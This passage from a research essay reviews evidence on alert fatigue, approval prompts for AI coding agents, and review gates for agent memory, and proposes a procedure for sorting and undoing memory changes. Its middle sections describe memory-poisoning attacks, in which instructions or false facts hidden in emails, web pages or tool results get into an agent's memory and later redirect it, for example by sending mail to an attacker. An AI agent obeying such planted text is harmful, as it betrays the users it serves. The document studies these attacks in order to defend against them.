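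Few of the remedies have been tested in realistic conditions. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset offered evidence from working centres. Most of the rest used public test data or simulations. They also define alert fatigue very broadly, counting it as present when too many alerts go undecided, the false positive rate is too high, or analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. Only the last of these measures a decline in the reviewer. Alerts can also go undecided because a centre has too few staff.

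The figures quoted in the press are even weaker evidence. Many come from surveys that software vendors sponsor and staff answer from memory. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a survey of 350 people by the research firm IDC and the security company FireEye. More than a third of the managers and analysts said they ignored alerts when the queue was full. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* reports on another survey, which the Ponemon Institute ran for the vendor Crogl. Its 649 respondents reported an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which their teams investigated 37%.

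One survey's figure of a third is the share of analysts who ignore alerts, while the other's figure of nearly two thirds is the share of alerts that are ignored. If every analyst in a centre skipped one alert a year, the first measure would be 100% and the second close to zero. The term "investigated" is also vague. The Illinois centre's software blocked 45% of alerts without involving anyone, and a respondent there could reasonably have counted those alerts as investigated or not.

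Chuvakin (2024), who works on security at Google Cloud, collected seven statistics of this kind in *Anton's Alert Fatigue* and found them conflicting and mostly useless, except to confirm that teams feel overwhelmed. He thinks a team should first find out whether its problem is false alerts, benign alerts, alerts that are hard to judge, or too many good ones. He recalls an analyst who needed two days and tickets to three other departments to establish that one alert was false, a difficulty that a count of daily alerts would not have revealed.

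### An alert that two teams saw

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses, so some details may be wrong. The intruders entered the network on 12 November. On 30 November they installed software to send the card data out, and Target's new FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert. Target's antivirus program had flagged the same server around the same time. The intruders updated their software on 2 and 3 December, which set off more alerts, and the data began to leave on 2 December. Target officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

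It is unclear whether the volume of alerts played a role at Target, which people often cite as a case of too many alerts. Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that employees could have taken the alert, which had the generic name "malware.binary", for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently, but they give no count of alerts.

More evidence points to a failure of ownership. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target's security team in Bangalore escalated the alert to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. So the Bangalore team had noticed the alert among all the others and judged it important. FireEye's product could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Many centres do the same because they don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business.

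The interviews suggest why passing an alert on can achieve so little. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they could notify a customer but had no authority to shut anything down. They also forwarded many alarms because they feared missing something. Each referral protects the sender and adds to the recipient's queue. In an office that shares an agent, an assistant who is unsure about a proposed memory might forward it to the manager for the same reason. Someone needs both the authority to reject the entry and the duty to decide by a set time.

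Working hours also affect when analysts discover attacks. In the break-in that set off 1,101 alerts at the Illinois centre, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker got in. An analyst cut off the machine at 7:11. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., even though the centre operates day and night.

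An approval gate keeps the agent from using a quarantined memory until someone approves it, whereas at Target the malicious software kept running when nobody responded to the FireEye alert. A system that activates changes immediately loses this protection, because ignoring a notice then has the same result as approving the change.

### Browser warnings

Security analysts work through a queue of alerts during a shift, but a warning interrupts ordinary computer users while they are trying to do something else, much as an agent's request for approval does. By the early 2010s, many security researchers believed that people clicked through browser warnings almost regardless of the content. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this belief with records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Both browsers have changed since then, so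 the results describe only the versions of that time.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Fake site that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings in five of the six cells. The exception was Chrome's identity warning, which appears when there is a problem with the certificate a site uses to prove its identity. Such errors often come from a careless site owner rather than an attacker, so clicking through can be the right decision.

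Both browsers were warning about the same problem, but they differed in ways that could explain the gap. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered a user's exception by default, while Chrome asked again on later visits. Some of Chrome's 70% therefore came from people repeating a decision they had already made, just as clinicians in New York nearly always overrode a drug alert they had overridden before. The browsers also had different users, which may also have contributed to the gap.

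In *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Reeder and colleagues at Google showed some Chrome users a warning styled like Firefox's. Fewer of them clicked through, but appearance explained only part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described a full redesign of these warnings. They wanted to write a warning that people would understand, but reported that they had failed. They also made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to proceed behind a less obvious link. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

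This was a success for a browser, because a user who wrongly turns back usually loses little. But if a large "Reject" button in a memory gate made the shop owner turn down more proposals without understanding them any better, she would stop some bad entries and lose many good ones. Friction improves judgement only when it makes the person look at something relevant, which is why some login prompts ask the user to type a number shown on another screen.

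### Repetition and appearance

Experiments can help test whether people respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times, since the researcher controls how often the same warning appears. This could not be determined from hospital records. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings in a scanner that tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in regions that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept declining. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance between showings, for example with new colours or movement.

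A person who recognises a familiar warning needs less effort to read it and may still respond correctly, so less visual processing does not necessarily mean a worse decision. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, addresses this with two longer experiments. In the first, participants returned to the scanner each day of a working week, and the researchers also tracked their eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could do. They heeded fewer of the warnings as the weeks went by. The decline was much slower among those who saw warnings that changed in appearance, and their adherence was still high at the end.

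The phone experiment is the best evidence here that habituation affects what people do, because the two groups behaved differently when the main difference between them was how the warning looked. It also supports the prediction that changing a prompt's appearance should restore some of a habituated reviewer's attention. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and people may eventually get used to the variation too. Reviewers also can't tell from a new colour whether an item is dangerous.

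Habituation does not seem to be the main reason people ignore modern browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about a warning they had just seen. Their reasons varied with the situation, often involving trust in a familiar site, and no single problem dominated, including habituation. People may not notice their own habituation, so a survey could miss some of it. But a person who continues because she knows the site is making a judgement, and changing the warning's colour would not correct that judgement if it was wrong.

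The medical studies did not establish how much of the variation in override rates came from the alerts' content, because kidney and allergy warnings differ in both content and appearance. Google's experiments changed the screen while keeping the hazard the same, and people's responses still shifted substantially. High dismissal rates are common in both fields, but the rate for one design is a poor predictor of the rate for another, even when both concern the same risk.

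## What people approve when AI agents ask

Researchers have also begun to measure how people respond to requests from AI agents. The main studies date from 2026, and most concern coding agents, which write software and often ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. These requests resemble memory proposals more than medication alerts or browser warnings do. But only one of the studies tested memory review, so most of the lessons for a memory gate are inferences.

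### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. As in the office example, a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. The figure for plans is more useful because it shows that people do say no to this agent, but it doesn't show that they read plans more carefully. A harmless plan may still not be what the user wanted, and sending it back is an ordinary way to steer the work. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

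Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw, so it understates how much they let through.

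### One dangerous command per tester

To measure how many bad commands people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The replacement was a seeded test item, a known bad item that does no harm if someone approves it.

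Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 86.4% missed it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance alone could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the set-up could shift it much more. The testers worked in a test environment, where a careless approval could not damage their own files, so some may have approved the command because they thought nothing was at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half.

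Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether everyone catches about one bad command in seven or one person in seven catches them all. If everyone catches some, a second reviewer would catch some of what the first one missed. If only certain people catch them, it would be better to choose one of those people as the reviewer.

The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command, or how many testers saw it after 50 prompts. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to get that far, the difference in testers explains part of the fall. If the timing was random, the fall is good evidence that a long run of prompts makes review worse, though either habituation or tiredness could be the cause.

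The company also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and poor human review strengthened its case. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation that the automated check resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

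### Reviewers who become more approving

Anthropic's testers worked for a single session, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used seven months of records from 2025 to see whether people change as they gain experience with coding agents. The records cover pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before they go in. The team studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

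| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without deciding either way. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

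Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approval of the agents' code. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. Their backlogs may have grown, making them slower to respond but more willing to approve. Or they may have become used to approving and inspected the code less. Reviewers probably didn't become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' later pull requests were no smaller than their earlier ones, so size probably doesn't explain the rise.

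Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people often comment on code when they have found something wrong with it. Better code would therefore bring more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. The companies behind the four main agents all updated them during 2025, and the team acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

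They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, since any improvement in the agents should follow the date. Experience predicted approval better than the date did. But the two rise together, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, which is very few for telling their effects apart. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks, in which case the code would have improved as they gained experience. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it can't show whether reviewers spent longer reading.

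The rise in approval is therefore clear, but we don't know what causes it. To find out, someone would have to go back and judge which of the approved changes were bad, as pharmacists have done with patients' charts.

### Rules written in advance

A person could set rules beforehand instead of answering prompts one at a time. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people with no professional background in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading the person's private messages.

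One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and people decided on the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
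| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each step (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their difference from the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer prompts than the people who approved each step, but did not reliably save time once the time they spent writing rules was counted.

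Yan preregistered the study, fixing the outcomes and main analyses before collecting the data. Yan assigned the first participants to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the rules group alone, and later recruits can differ from earlier ones. The gap was 25.0 points among the randomly assigned participants, so the later recruits didn't cause it, although only 16 people in that smaller sample had written rules.

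The rules did little because they settled so few decisions. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation was unrequested, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known the actions would be unrequested. But when the prompt appeared, they usually agreed. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

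The approval rate of 66.8% may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because people who chose "never" had already removed some of the actions they objected to. But across all the unrequested actions, with or without a prompt, about 60% went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the group that approved each step. People who have written rules may feel that the system has already dealt with the worst cases, but Yan did not test this explanation. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so their sense of protection was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

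An unrequested action isn't always harmful. Among those who approved each step, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. More worryingly, people in the rules group approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take. Some may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but they were not asked why.

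The participants who approved each step still did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of the unrequested actions. These participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and each prompt described its action in plain words. Any of these differences could have helped them.

### What the prompt shows

Coding agents usually show the user a command without describing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that lost, damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the request (a few involved both).

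In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The prompt also included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. The script changed only one word in the user's files, but the user had to work this out from the code.

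A short command can be just as hard to judge. Running a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user could read the whole prompt without knowing what the script would do. The reports show that review can fail even when the reviewer is paying attention, but they can't show how common this is, because people write about disasters and not about uneventful approvals.

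For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% of survey respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, so careless approval may well be more common than they suggest.

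Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry. If the shop owner always approves changes to her inbox rules, an agent with memory could easily make this mistake and save "no need to ask about inbox rules" as her preference.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could explain this difference. Some of these quick approvals were probably reasonable, but the survey didn't cover whether the actions were risky in context.

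Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code differs from approving an action, because a reviewer can reread code but has to predict what an action will do. Even so, developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new text line by line, reported looking more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. But 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

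### From actions to memories

A proposed memory is usually a sentence or a short procedure, so the reviewer can read the whole change. This avoids much of the trouble with opaque commands, unless a skill contains a script. The effects can still be hard to foresee, even when the text is clear. The shop owner can easily read the line that archives the supplier's mail, but will notice the problem only by imagining an unpaid invoice arriving later. Reviewing a memory therefore means reading a text, as in code review, and also predicting its effects, the same task that makes actions hard to approve.

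*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested memory review directly. The study divided 132 people who had used AI coding tools into three equal groups. Each person spent about two hours building two web applications with an agent. In one group, the agent saved memories automatically. In another, the person and the agent shared an editable text file. In the third, the agent proposed entries, and the person accepted, edited or dismissed them before the agent could save them.

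After each session, participants rated how closely the stored entries matched what they wanted. The average match was 88.0% with approval, 77.6% with automatic saving and 66.2% with the shared file. People in the approval group took about 25 actions each to control the agent's memory, compared with fewer than one in the other groups, but they did not report a heavier workload.

These results are encouraging, but people who have just approved an entry are likely to say they wanted it. The approval group could also see which memories the agent was using during each task, so the results can't be attributed to approval alone. And Zhang and colleagues planted no bad entries, so their study can't measure how often reviewers miss them.

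Their other results suggest that people may want an approval step more than they enjoy using it. In interviews before the experiment, all 12 developers wanted the agent to ask before saving a memory, although 11 rarely looked at individual entries. When nine developers later used the system on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer confirmations. One thought the agent should save a stated naming-style preference without asking.

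As in Anthropic's experiment, people reviewing memory proposals will probably approve many of the bad ones when requests are frequent and bad ones are rare, though the exact figures will probably differ. Few people will see 50 memory proposals in one sitting unless they let the queue build up, and then the last items may get as little attention as the late prompts in the experiment. A permission prompt also holds up the agent's work until the user answers, which encourages a quick click, while a memory in quarantine can wait until the user has time to read it.

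The code-review study is a closer match, because its reviewers read proposed text from agents over several months. Approval rates for memories may well rise too, and whoever runs the gate would find it just as hard to tell whether the agent had improved or the reviewer had stopped looking. Yan's result may also apply, since it concerns ordinary users making choices about broad categories. The shop owner might set "ask" for most kinds of memory and then approve nearly everything.

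The delay before a memory takes effect probably makes review harder than these studies suggest. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified the faulty output when a defect caused a visible failure, but they often missed the defect and remained confident when the code passed the available checks. A bad memory is more like a defect that passes the checks, because it raises no error. Most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the damage to their files immediately, which gave them a reason to read the next prompt more carefully, but the shop owner might not remember approving the rule by the time she discovered her mistake.

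## Deciding which memory changes wait for a person

If people approve most of what an agent submits, a review gate should hold only the changes that deserve a careful look. A designer has to choose those changes before anyone has judged them, based on what harm a bad entry could do and how much of it someone could reverse later.

### How bad entries get in

Many bad entries are honest errors, as when the agent misreads a date or confuses two customers with the same surname. Others were correct when the agent saved them but are now out of date, like last spring's price list. The line that archives the packaging supplier's mail is too general, because it was right for the Monday it came from but won't be right every Monday. OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the November 2026 manual page on what its agents learn unprompted, lists several lessons that the background review should not save, including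 details true of only one request, temporary failures, and negative claims about tools. If an agent finds the calendar down one Tuesday and saves "the calendar doesn't work", it may avoid the calendar for months after the repair.

Planted content is harder to deal with because somebody has designed it to get through. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who cannot touch an agent's memory and can only put text where the agent will read it. They describe four channels by which such text can end up in memory:

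- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something, even though the instruction sits in a document and not in the user's message.
- The agent follows a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant.
- When a conversation gets too long, the agent condenses it and saves the summary, which mixes the user's words with everything else the agent has read.
- The agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a skill.

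A memory change follows a visible request only when someone directly tells the agent to remember something. When the agent applies a policy, summarizes a conversation or writes up a task, it decides what to keep. An approval gate that covers only "remember this" commands therefore misses the other three kinds of change.

Dash and colleagues tested the channels on OpenClaw and Hermes with 3,240 cases. In each, they hid an instruction or false fact in material for a task and checked whether it reached the agent's memory. They then made a related request in a new session to see whether the entry changed what the agent did.

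| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that put planted content into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Share of those entries that changed later behaviour | 17% | 65% |
| Attempts that did both | about 5% | about 43% |

The bottom row multiplies the two rates for each kind of attack and averages the results. (The OpenClaw figures leave out attacks through learned skills, which the tested set-up did not have.)

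Much of the difference comes from how the two agents handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and copies its memory into every session, while OpenClaw's agent reads its memory only when it runs a search. False claims worded as ordinary facts got into memory in 65% of attempts on Hermes and 8% on OpenClaw, so a stricter saving policy can probably keep out a lot of planted content before any person gets involved. The exact rates may not carry over to other agents, because the team used a single, fairly old model and gave the agent mail and web pages as a labelled block of text instead of letting it fetch them.

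*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports much higher rates for agents that work as email assistants. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the planted messages got into memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did. The first figure is high more because agents of this kind tend to keep every interaction than because the attackers were skilled. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves it, and when the user next asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A reviewer could read that memory carefully and find nothing odd in the wording.

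Both studies looked at what happens soon after the agent saves an entry. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content for longer. For each of five memory systems, the researchers planted one text in one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. When all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking, the planted instruction affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After the researchers tuned the attacks to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

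An agent often shows no sign of a planted instruction in the session where it first reads it. In tuned attacks on one of the systems, Graphiti, the agent followed the instruction in only 4% of those sessions, but in 30% of runs it followed the instruction at least once later. A user watching the first session would usually have had no reason to check the memory. The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. The instruction then affected at most 5% of later tasks, although with one system it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs.

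These three studies concern agent memory directly, but none of them had a person review memory changes before they were saved. They also measure how often attempts to plant entries succeed, not how often anyone tries, so they don't show how common planted entries are in an ordinary user's queue. For most people, planted entries are probably far rarer than honest errors.

Even with automatic detection, designers still have to choose which memory changes wait for a person. Dash and colleagues tried four existing detectors of hidden instructions. The best one flagged 68% of the attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording but only 43% of those worded as ordinary content. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks helped little. An entry's origin and possible effects are therefore a better basis than its wording for deciding whether it should wait.

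### Four questions about an entry

The sorting procedure below is a proposal based on this evidence and still needs testing with real reviewers. The program that manages the memory should apply it to each proposed entry before the agent can use the text. Where possible, the program should answer the procedure's questions from its own records rather than rely on the agent, because planted content that has misled the agent about a fact can also mislead it about the risk.

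The source of a memory entry is whoever or whatever supplied its content, since the agent nearly always does the writing. It may be the user's statement, the agent's experience of its own work, or outside material such as an email, a web page or a file from someone else. An entry that combines sources is classified by its least trusted source, so the summary of a conversation that included a web page counts as outside material. Dash and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably identify where text came from once several sources share its context. The program therefore has to record the origin when the agent reads the material, and it should treat an entry of unknown origin as outside material.

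One factor in deciding whether a memory change waits for a person is how many later tasks or agents the entry will reach. That depends on when the program loads the entry. If it copies the memory into every session, as Hermes does, a note about parcels is present when the agent pays a bill. The entry's topic can be a misleading guide to its reach. In four of the five memory systems in MemoryDojo, content planted to affect one kind of work sometimes also affected another.

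One criterion is whether a memory change can trigger actions. It does if it leads the agent to do something it would not otherwise have done, or changes the recipient, amount or file involved. Facts can do this as well as instructions. For example, "The accountant has a new address" changes where the agent sends the next tax return. Removing a check also counts, because later actions can then go ahead without it.

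Whether a memory change should wait for a person depends partly on whether someone can fully undo it. The system must be able to roll back the change completely, and any effects outside the system must also be reversible. For example, the shop owner can move a misfiled message back to her inbox, but she cannot recall a document sent to a stranger.

The program then takes the first of these routes that fits:

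1. Block the entry until someone approves it if it can trigger an action and nobody could fully undo the effects. Block it as well if outside material supplied the content and the entry can trigger any action or affect more than one kind of task.
2. Hold it for a delay if the agent worked it out from its own experience and it will affect every run of a recurring task, or any other agent.
3. Apply it at once, with a notice and an undo button, if it can trigger an action or affect many tasks.
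4. Save it freely in all other cases.

Eight entries that the shop owner's agent might propose show how this works.

| Proposed entry | Source | Reach | Triggers an action? | Fully reversible? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The stock spreadsheet is in the Shop folder" | Owner | Stock tasks | No | Yes | Save freely |
| "The depot's tracking numbers start with PX" | Depot's website | Parcel searches | No | Yes | Save freely |
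| "File product photos by month" | Owner's correction | Every batch of photos | Yes, moves files | Yes | Notice and undo |
| "Leave returns out of the stock report" | Agent's own work | Every weekly report | No | Yes | Delay |
| "Restart the label printer after a jam" | Agent's own work | Her agent and her assistant's | Yes, restarts a device | Yes | Delay |
| "Archive the packaging supplier's mail" | Agent's own work and incoming mail | Every Monday | Yes, hides messages | No, a payment may be late | Block |
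| "The accountant has a new email address" | Incoming email | All mail to the accountant | Yes, changes the recipient | No | Block |
| "No need to ask about inbox rules" | Agent's reading of past approvals | Every later inbox rule | Yes, removes a check | No | Block |

Outside material does not always need to wait. If the tracking-number entry is wrong, a search fails and somebody looks up the right number. The last entry should wait in any system because it changes what the gate will hold from then on.

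An entry on the delay route stays in quarantine for a set time and then takes effect unless someone objects or later events contradict it. Delay makes sense only when an error is likely to show up in that time. If the owner adds the returns to next week's stock report by hand, the agent has its answer without asking her. A week's delay would not have exposed the error in the supplier rule, because the unpaid invoice came three weeks later. Delay also does not protect against planted content, because nothing need happen in the meantime to contradict it. With one of the MemoryDojo systems, planted content was still affecting about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after it arrived. If nobody looks at an entry during the delay, it takes effect, so the procedure blocks risky outside material instead.

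For payments and new recipients, it seems sensible to check both the memory entry and its first use. If the agent asks for confirmation when it first uses the accountant's new address, the owner can see which tax return is about to go there. A designer could let the agent save entries freely and check only the actions they lead to, but one entry can affect dozens of actions, and people often approve action prompts without noticing the problem, as most of Anthropic's testers did. For most other entries, one check on the memory takes less attention than repeated checks on the actions that follow from it.

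Torres and colleagues describe a defence that doesn't involve a person. It applies a policy to what the agent may save and can optionally screen each entry again when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduced the success of their attack with little loss of usefulness. The second check may catch an entry that looked harmless when it was saved, but it is designed to find hidden instructions and would be less likely to stop an honest error.

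The procedure will also make mistakes, because it relies on the program to identify which tools an entry might affect, and a new tool can change the answer. A note about a customer's delivery preferences affects no tools until the agent can book couriers. When an agent gains a new tool, someone should therefore sort its existing entries again. The share of entries blocked for review also has to fit the time reviewers have, so an owner may need to stop the agent from learning some things at all.

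### What undo requires

An undo button makes it reasonable to let a change take effect without approval, but only if pressing it brings about a full rollback.

Saved versions are the easiest part of that to provide. Under its November 2026 design for learned skills, OpenClaw saves a full copy of a skill before every change and keeps the newest ten. It also saves the current version before restoring an old one, so a user can reverse a mistaken undo. But ten versions may not go back far enough. If a skill changes every other day, they cover about twenty days, and the shop owner discovered her mistake after three weeks. Restoring a complete earlier version also removes the good changes made since, which she would have to put back by hand.

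Restoring an earlier version does not immediately replace every copy in use. When a user edits a learned skill in OpenClaw, a task already under way can keep using the copy it loaded until the next turn. This hardly matters for an inbox rule, but a long unattended job could do a lot of work with the old instructions.

Before the owner can use a saved version, she must know which entry caused the trouble. OpenClaw's change feed records who changed a skill, when and why, so it would show her that a background review wrote the archive rule on a certain Monday. Full provenance would also link the rule to the messages from which the agent drew the lesson. That link matters most with planted content, because one malicious email may have produced several entries, and she can find them all once she has found the email. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's origin when it is written,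 so that the system can later quarantine entries from an untrusted source or give them less weight.

Derived entries are the hardest part of this decision. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the planted text arrived to identify the entries that originally held it, then checked whether later tasks retrieved those entries or newer ones. Planted content spread beyond its original entries in all five systems. Among the later tasks that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one newer entry containing it when the attacks were untuned, and 37% to 63% did when the attacks were tuned.

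The agent had rewritten some older, harmless entries to include the planted content, so deleting the original entry and everything created after it would not have removed every copy. Searching for the original words would not have been enough either, because a memory system may reword a text while keeping its meaning. The researchers used a language model to recognise such rewrites.

A system that records which entries the agent used to write each new one can do better. Suppose the shop owner's agent uses the archive rule to write a monthly note that supplier mail is mostly receipts. It then uses that note, along with the owner's remark that the box maker sends its invoices by post, to write a rule for the box maker's mail. To undo the archive rule, the program would follow these steps:

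1. Find every entry derived from the rule, directly or through other entries. Here these are the monthly note and the box maker's rule.
2. Put them all in quarantine, so that the agent stops using them while the program works out what to keep.
3. Delete the entries that have no other support. The monthly note goes.
4. Rebuild the others from their remaining sources. The box maker's rule now rests only on what the owner said about invoices.
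5. List the actions the agent took under any of these entries, so that a person can repair what the program cannot. For the shop owner, this list would contain the archived invoice.

A record of which memory entries the agent used is easy to keep when the agent looks up a few for each task. The record is much less useful when the program loads the whole memory every time, because the agent then writes every later entry with any bad entry already loaded. The program can treat all those later entries as suspect and lose a lot of good material, or trust the agent's account of what it relied on and risk leaving copies of the error in memory. Mistakes are therefore harder to undo in a memory that loads automatically, so changes to it need stricter checks before they are saved.

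A planted procedure can also be harder to remove when an agent revises its skills after use. Dash and colleagues warn that the agent can treat each run that ends without an error as evidence that the procedure works, and then build further improvements around it. By the time the user finds the planted step, other steps may depend on it. OpenClaw's undo can reverse everything that one background review changed, including skills the review created. If a later review had built on the bad skill, the user would have to find and reverse that change separately.

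### How OpenClaw's default changed

OpenClaw has moved between several of these routes in just over six months, and dated copies of its manual show the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to a learned skill by default |
|---|---|
| 25 May | The feature was off. If a user turned it on, skills waited for approval. |
| 24 June | The agent wrote a proposal and had to ask before activating it. |
| 15 July | The agent wrote a proposal and could activate it without a further prompt. |
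| 20 September | A background review edited skills directly, with no automatic snapshot. |
| 15 October (beta) | Changes took effect at once, with the previous version saved. Proposals were gone. |
| 28 November | Changes took effect at once, with the previous version saved. Drafts for review were optional. |

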